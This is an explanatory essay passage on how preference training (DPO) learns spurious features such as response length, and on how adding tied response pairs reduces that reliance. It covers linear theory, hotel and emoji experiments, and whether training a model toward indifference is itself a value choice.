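The theory behind the method uses the same kind of linear policy as the earlier account of silent features. Causal features are the ones that determine how good a response is. For each training pair, let d be the preferred response's features minus the other response's features, and let θ be the change in the policy's weights since the reference model. As in that account, the gradient of the DPO loss for the pair is

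−β · (1 − σ(βθ·d)) · d.

When the margin βθ·d is small, σ(βθ·d) is close to ½ + βθ·d/4. Substituting this and averaging over all pairs turns the gradient into

−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ,

where μ is the average of d and Σ is the average of the products d·dᵀ. So μ records how much more of each feature the preferred responses have, and Σ records how much the features vary within pairs and how closely they vary together. The weights stop changing when the gradient is zero, which happens when

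Σθ = (2/β)μ.

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two sources of spurious reliance described earlier, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias (μ_s is not zero) and correlation leakage (Σ_cs is not zero). Suppose β is 1, both features have a variance of 1, and preferred responses are 0.05 higher in quality on average. The table shows what the policy learns about quality and a spurious feature such as length.

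| Average extra length of preferred responses | Covariance of length and quality | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the third row, better responses tend to be longer, but the preferred responses aren't longer than the rejected ones. The policy can fit this only by penalizing length. In the last row, the two sources cancel, so the policy ignores length.

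More data from the same source would not remove the reliance, because μ and Σ would stay the same. In their general proof, Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into a part that shrinks as the dataset grows and a part that remains even with unlimited data because the features are related differently in deployment.

### Raters who ignore the spurious feature

The two sources cancel exactly when

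μ_s = Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c.

The paper treats this as an exception. Under its theorem, either source "generically" produces spurious weight, meaning in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. Because the same raters' choices produce both averages, that claim is less precise than it would be if the averages were unrelated.

Take raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model and care only about quality. Let x be the difference between two responses before anyone labels them, and suppose a rater prefers the first with probability σ(w·x_c). Then d equals x if the rater picks the first response and −x otherwise, so for a given x the average of d is

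(2σ(w·x_c) − 1) · x ≈ ½ (w·x_c) · x.

Averaging over all pairs gives μ_c = ½Σ_cc w and μ_s = ½Σ_sc w, which satisfy the condition for cancellation. In the example, the responses such raters prefer would be 0.025 longer on average, only because better responses are longer, and the policy would learn to ignore length. The extra 0.015 in the first row must come from something else.

This result also holds without the approximation. If the policy can represent the raters' scores and nothing limits the size of its weights, minimizing the exact loss on unlimited data recovers those scores, with no weight on length. In the linearized model, even perfectly consistent raters satisfy the condition if the features follow a joint bell curve. So unlimited preference data doesn't create spurious reliance on a feature merely because that feature is correlated with quality.

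The reliance can still arise in several ordinary ways. Raters may favor long answers, which makes the reward slightly wrong. The network may represent quality only roughly, so length supplies some of the missing information. Training may also end too soon. At the start θ is zero, and the gradient pushes every weight in proportion to μ, so the weight on length grows at first even if it would eventually return to zero. In one of the paper's simulations, the raters ignored the spurious features entirely, but the weights on those features rose before drifting down. After 15,000 steps the weights had not reached the predicted level, which the researchers attribute to margins too large for the approximation.

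Another of the paper's linear experiments is harder to reconcile with this. Its labels also depended only on causal features, yet accuracy settled just below chance when the researchers reversed the correlation. They had capped the size of the weights, which gives the model a reason to use a correlated feature for extra confidence, but a cap alone should have left accuracy above chance.

### What a tie does to the weights

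Suppose two equally good responses differ only in length, and the policy's margin in favor of the longer one is 1. If the coin flip picks the longer response as the winner, the factor 1 − σ(m) in the gradient is 0.27, and training raises the weight on length a little. If it picks the shorter one, the factor is 0.73, and training lowers the weight by much more. On average the weight falls until the margin reaches zero. Because the responses are equal in quality, the pair does not directly change the weight on quality.

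Now make 30 percent of the training pairs ties whose responses differ by 2 in length. In the first row of the table, the weight on length falls from 0.04 to about 0.012, and the weight on quality rises from 0.08 to about 0.094. Quality gains because length no longer takes credit for part of its effect. For a single spurious feature, the linearized model gives

new θ_s / old θ_s = 1 / (1 + k·t/v), with k = (1 − α)/α,

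where α is the share of ordinary pairs, t is the average squared difference in the ties, and v = Σ_ss − Σ_cs²/Σ_cc is the variation in length that quality can't account for. Here the ratio is 0.30.

Training on ties helps once the correlation between length and quality changes. Before training on ties, the policy's average margin in favor of the better response is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0056. If better responses are instead shorter by the same amount, the margin drops to 0.0024, a loss of 57 percent. After training on ties, the same change reduces the margin from 0.0052 to 0.0042, a loss of 19 percent.

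Ties reduce reliance only on the features they vary, and they can shift that reliance to other features. Suppose a policy has a weight of 0.04 on length and none on headings, neither feature is correlated with quality, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Unlimited ties that vary only length would drive the weight on length to zero, but the weight on headings would rise to 0.036. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it bounds a combined measure of spurious reliance and not each weight separately. Varying many features at once therefore seems better, and it would also cover some features nobody has thought to list.

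Picking the winner of each tie by coin flip can still favor one side by chance. Among 1,000 ties that vary the same feature, one side's share of wins will typically differ from 50 percent by about 1.6 percentage points. If no other data bear on the feature, the loss is then lowest at a margin of about 0.06. The margin is β times the change in the policy's log-odds, so with β at 0.1, even this small margin would change the odds between the two kinds of response by a factor of about 1.9. Adding every pair twice, once with each winner, avoids the problem.

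### Shortcuts and hotels

Moya and colleagues also tested tie training in networks where the linear theory doesn't hold exactly. In one experiment, a fixed random network mixed causal and spurious features, and a second network learned to predict preferences from the result. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, the second network's accuracy was about 25 percent, well below chance, and it stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy under the reversed correlations rose to about 70 percent with the larger training sets, and accuracy under the original correlations stayed about the same.

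The design of this experiment made reliance on a spurious feature especially likely. One such feature tracked quality with far less noise than the causal features did, so it predicted the training labels well. Real data can have this property too, since an answer's length is much easier to measure than its accuracy. But the result only shows what happens when a spurious feature is the better predictor, not how often that happens.

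The other test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on things such as price, star rating and distance from the guest's destination. In training, better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, with a correlation of 0.99. The table gives accuracy after DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with and without ties making up 30 percent of the total.

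| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ sharply in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With ties whose spurious features still follow value | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The models trained on ties saw more pairs, but that can't explain the whole gain, because the two kinds of tie gave different results. When the researchers varied the share of ties, a 10 percent share produced about half the improvement that a 50 percent share did.

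The model trained on sharply contrasting ties did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation. One likely reason is that in the reversed test, two hotels of nearly equal value also have similar lobbies and staff numbers, so a small leftover weight on those features rarely changes the answer. Without a correlation, two nearly equal hotels can have very different lobbies, and the same small weight can decide between them. Many open choices would resemble the uncorrelated case, with options that differ little in quality but a lot in something else.

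All of these tests are small and synthetic. The researchers wrote the rule for a hotel's value, so they knew which features were spurious, and they used ties to address the same features whose correlation they later reversed. Nobody has shown that tie training reduces sycophancy in a model like OLMo 3, where the relevant feature may be something about one model's writing style that no person would notice.

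### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties do much more than others. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues calculate the effect of adding a single tie. Averaged over both possible winners, its gradient is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d,

where m is the policy's current margin between the two responses. If m is zero, the tie changes nothing. Otherwise its effect on spurious reliance also depends on how the rest of the training data resist the push, and some ties make the reliance worse. In a linear test, this calculation correctly predicted whether a tie would help or hurt 99.8 percent of the time.

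The full calculation takes a lot of compute in a large model, so the researchers also tried choosing the ties with the largest margins, whichever response the policy favored. They prove that this is the best rule that uses only margins, if the ties differ in spurious features in much the same pattern as ordinary pairs. Choosing by margin worked about as well as the full calculation, and sometimes better. With 500 ties, it gave 92.1 percent accuracy on a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, compared with 74.6 percent for ties chosen at random.

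A second, more realistic task used pairs from a safety dataset in which one response is safe and the other isn't. The researchers inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them, then made ties by pairing the safe response with a copy that had no emojis. On test data where the safe response usually had fewer emojis, the model's accuracy was 68.4 percent after training with 500 ties chosen by margin and 59.3 percent with 500 chosen at random.

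Choosing ties by margin could backfire if some of them are mistakes. A policy may assign a large margin to a pair because it relies on something spurious, or because one response really is better and the person who called them equal missed it. Suppose a pool has 9,500 real ties, whose margins have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 500 false ones, whose margins have a standard deviation of 2. Among pairs with a margin above 1.5 in either direction, about 90 percent would be false ties. Training on these pairs would teach the model to ignore real differences in quality. This was very unlikely in the hotel and emoji tasks, because the researchers made each tie by changing only features that were spurious by design.

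### Someone has to judge what is equal

Outside such tasks, developers must rely on raters, and a biased rater's ties reflect the bias. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is its quality plus b times its polish. When the rater calls two answers equal, the more polished one must be lower in quality by b times the difference in polish. A tie trains the policy to give the two answers equal implicit reward, so the weight it learns for polish is b times the weight it learns for quality, as in the rater's scores. Training on ties can therefore remove any reliance on polish beyond the rater's own, but it can't remove the rater's bias. It would make sense to have more careful raters judge the ties, or to give raters more time.

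Still, asking for ties has an advantage over asking raters to pick the slightly better of two nearly equal answers. A small bias can decide such a close judgment, and the result then enters the data as a preference, whereas a tie is settled by a coin flip. The tied answers don't have to be exactly equal. In a linear simulation, Moya and colleagues used ties that differed slightly in quality and much more in spurious features, and the method still worked.

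A harder problem is that the person torn between the law and the clarinet would also report a tie, and balanced labels would train the model to treat the two careers as equally good. Likewise, if developers record an even split between raters with firm opposing views as a tie, the model learns an indifference that none of the raters felt.

### Ties leave inherited leanings alone

In DPO, θ is the change in the policy's weights since the reference model, so a tie pushes a weight back toward its reference value, not toward zero. The earlier policy started with a weight of 0.4 on concern for animals and favored the more concerned of two otherwise equal answers by 60 to 40. If training has not changed that weight, the two answers have the same implicit reward, and the policy will still favor the more concerned one by 60 to 40 however many such ties it trains on.

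The formulas in both papers on tie training support this. The theorem in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* bounds the change from the reference model. The gradient in *Selective Tie Learning* is zero when the policy gives the two responses equal implicit reward, which DPO measures relative to the reference model. The Llama experiments don't test the point, because the reliance to be removed came from the new preference data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* provides other evidence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added ties to preference data for translation and summarization, and found that the ties kept the policy closer to the reference model, even with the ordinary DPO loss.

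In an ordinary reward model, by contrast, ties push the weight itself toward zero, because the loss, as Moya and colleagues point out, is the DPO loss with β set to 1 and a reference of zero. Ties could therefore reduce a reward model's inherited preference for "love" or "freedom", if the tied answers differed in that respect. But the policy would keep its own leaning. In an earlier example, a policy began with odds of 3 to 1 for an answer that emphasizes relationships, and a biased reward model raised them to 22 to 1. Ties could remove the reward model's bias, but that would only return the odds to 3 to 1.

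Tie training thus works against leanings that preference training adds but preserves those the policy already had. This is good if pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have made the reference model honest, but ties in DPO won't help if those stages have made it slightly sycophantic. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model to have a known leaning, using it as the reference, and running DPO with ties that vary the same feature. The linear theory predicts that the leaning would remain.

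### Other uses of tied answers

Instead of tossing a coin, developers can use a statistical model in which a tie is a third possible outcome. In one that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the probability of a tie between responses whose scores differ by m is

P(tie) = ν / (ν + e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)),

where ν sets how common ties are overall. Minimizing −log P(tie) pushes m toward zero with strength sinh(m/2)/(ν + 2cosh(m/2)). If ν is zero, this is ½·tanh(m/2), the same push that a tie with balanced labels gives. If ν is 1 and m is small, it is two-thirds as strong. So the two methods do nearly the same thing to a tied pair.

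They may differ more in practice. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, while versions of DPO that model ties explicitly avoided this decline. Training on ties may therefore cause problems that don't show up when a model only has to choose between two hotels. Guo and colleagues' version of DPO, which has a separate loss for ties, also models them explicitly.

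Modeling ties explicitly doesn't solve the problem of disagreement, though. In Davidson's model, a tie counts as half a win for each side, so a hundred declared ties have the same effect on two answers' scores as a hundred votes split evenly between them. If the margin is still measured relative to a reference model, the trained model keeps the reference model's leanings here too.

The forum post *Calibrating indifference* proposes training a model to give equally good answers equal probability. One way to do this would be to penalize the square of log π(A) − log π(B), where A and B are equally good answers, with no reference model in the formula. That would move 3-to-1 odds between the two answers to even odds, which neither a tie in DPO nor a weaker KL penalty would do.

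It is hard to decide what should have equal probability. Suppose a model can solve a coding problem with a loop, which it can write in three ways, or with recursion, which it can write in only one. If all four texts were equally probable, the model would use a loop 75 percent of the time. Making the two methods equally probable would lower that to 50 percent, but someone would first have to sort the texts by method. Length causes a similar problem. Each additional word usually makes a text less probable, so a long answer and a short one can have very different probabilities even if the model is equally likely to convey the content of either. Averaging the log-probability over the words helps, but a model trained to make those averages equal would no longer choose evenly between the answers.

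People also don't always want a random choice. A programmer would rather have a model use loops throughout a project than switch style from one file to the next, for the same reason the shopper settled on the left-hand can of soup. Randomness is more useful when the same arbitrary choice would otherwise disadvantage the same people every time, as with the company choosing between equally qualified applicants, though drawing lots outside the model would be simpler there.

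Tie training also needs pairs of responses. Exact ties are common in reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, but the algorithm receives only a reward for each response, so there are no pairs to label as ties. The theory of tie training doesn't cover this case. The closest methods are those that adjust rewards to preserve variety, such as Sinha and colleagues' proposal to divide each reward by how often the answer occurs.

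### Choosing a default

Developers who don't want the model to be indifferent can choose which way it should lean and, in preference training, add pairs in which the favored option wins. They also need to decide how strongly it should lean, because if the favored option wins every pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, with no natural stopping point. If the favored option wins only 60 percent of the time, the margin stops growing at about 0.4. But with β at 0.1, even that margin multiplies the policy's odds of choosing the favored option by about 57, the same kind of amplification as in a near-tie.

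Some companies set such defaults in public documents. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says the company needs to decide when to shape Claude's attitudes actively and when to leave them to ordinary training data and generalization. Anthropic doesn't regard attitudes that arise by default as automatically truer, safer or more Claude's own, though it thinks leaving them alone may sometimes be right. It also counts inaction as a kind of action, and on that view a developer that doesn't choose a tie-breaker is still responsible for whatever pretraining and the learning algorithm supply.

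OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A general value applies to far more situations than a formatting rule. But the model has to work out what the value implies in each case, and if several interpretations fit all the training examples, its inductive bias determines which one it learns. Anthropic's approach of explaining its reasons has the same difficulty. An explanation can rule out interpretations that a bare rule would allow, as long as training teaches the model to act on the explanation rather than just repeat it.

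Written principles also leave many choices open. OpenAI's models, for example, disagreed on some requests even though all of their responses complied with the company's specification. A written principle affects a model's behavior only if developers include the relevant cases in training or the model learns to apply the principle to cases it has not seen. Otherwise, the model keeps its earlier habits.

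Pretraining data can also set a default by changing the reference model itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

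The fall from 45 to 9 percent cuts the odds by a factor of about eight. If post-training had rewarded aligned and misaligned answers equally and had reached its ideal policy, the whole factor would have survived. Since the differences shrank, post-training probably either favored one kind of answer or changed shared features along the way. The experiment still shows that developers can deliberately change a model's starting point, and that some of the change lasts.

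Pretraining data can give a model a better default, and ties in DPO can then help stop preference training from changing it by accident. But pretraining is expensive to repeat, so mistakes in it are harder to correct. Developers also have to decide which default they want before they have a finished model to examine. Text about well-behaved AI reflects someone's view of good behavior, and it may also teach traits the developers didn't intend. If the documents portray every good AI as cautious, for example, the model could learn caution along with honesty.

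### Is indifference a value choice?

Tie training still involves choosing which values a model should have, because training a model to be indifferent to a feature sets that feature's weight to zero, which is as specific a choice as setting it to 0.4. In the hotel task, the age of the building and the date of its last renovation are spurious only because the researchers left them out of the rule for a hotel's value. A real guest might care a lot whether the last renovation was in 2000 or 2024. If a developer used the same list of features to make ties for a travel assistant, the assistant would learn to disregard something its users want.

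Training a model to be indifferent to something also affects its choices when the options differ in other ways. Suppose raters compare recipes for clarity and call two of them equal, although one involves much more suffering for animals. A reward model trained on many such ties learns to give animal suffering no weight. It will then score a slightly clearer recipe higher however much more suffering it involves, which few people would call neutral.

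The case for treating indifference as special is that it leaves room for other people's values. If a model has no leaning between independence and family, its advice about a job far from home can depend on what the user says about their own life. If it leans even slightly toward independence, it applies that leaning in millions of conversations with people who never asked for it. There is no particular reason to keep a leaning that nobody chose, and setting it to zero removes at least one source of accidental influence. Designers also want models to be indifferent to some things, such as the number recorded in a coding model's reward log, or gaining influence that its task doesn't require.

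These are good reasons to train for indifference in particular cases, but indifference is still a choice. Developers who train a model not to care about influence think the alternative is dangerous, and they could defend that view to someone who disagreed. The recipe example suggests that developers can check whether indifference is appropriate by imagining the model giving up any amount of the feature for a trivial improvement in something else. That would be fine for emojis or the order of facts in a biography, but not for animal suffering or honesty, so developers need to decide how much weight to give those and train for it.

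Contested political questions fit neither group well. Nobody can set a weight that all users would accept, but a model that treats every position as equally good may mislead them about the evidence. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its opinions on the most divisive ones, but it should also avoid false balance. A developer building ties from political answers would have to make the same distinction. Treating both sides equally is reasonable when raters split evenly over how much a country should spend on defense. But if they split evenly over whether the climate is warming, labeling the answers as tied would train the model to treat a false answer as no worse than a true one.
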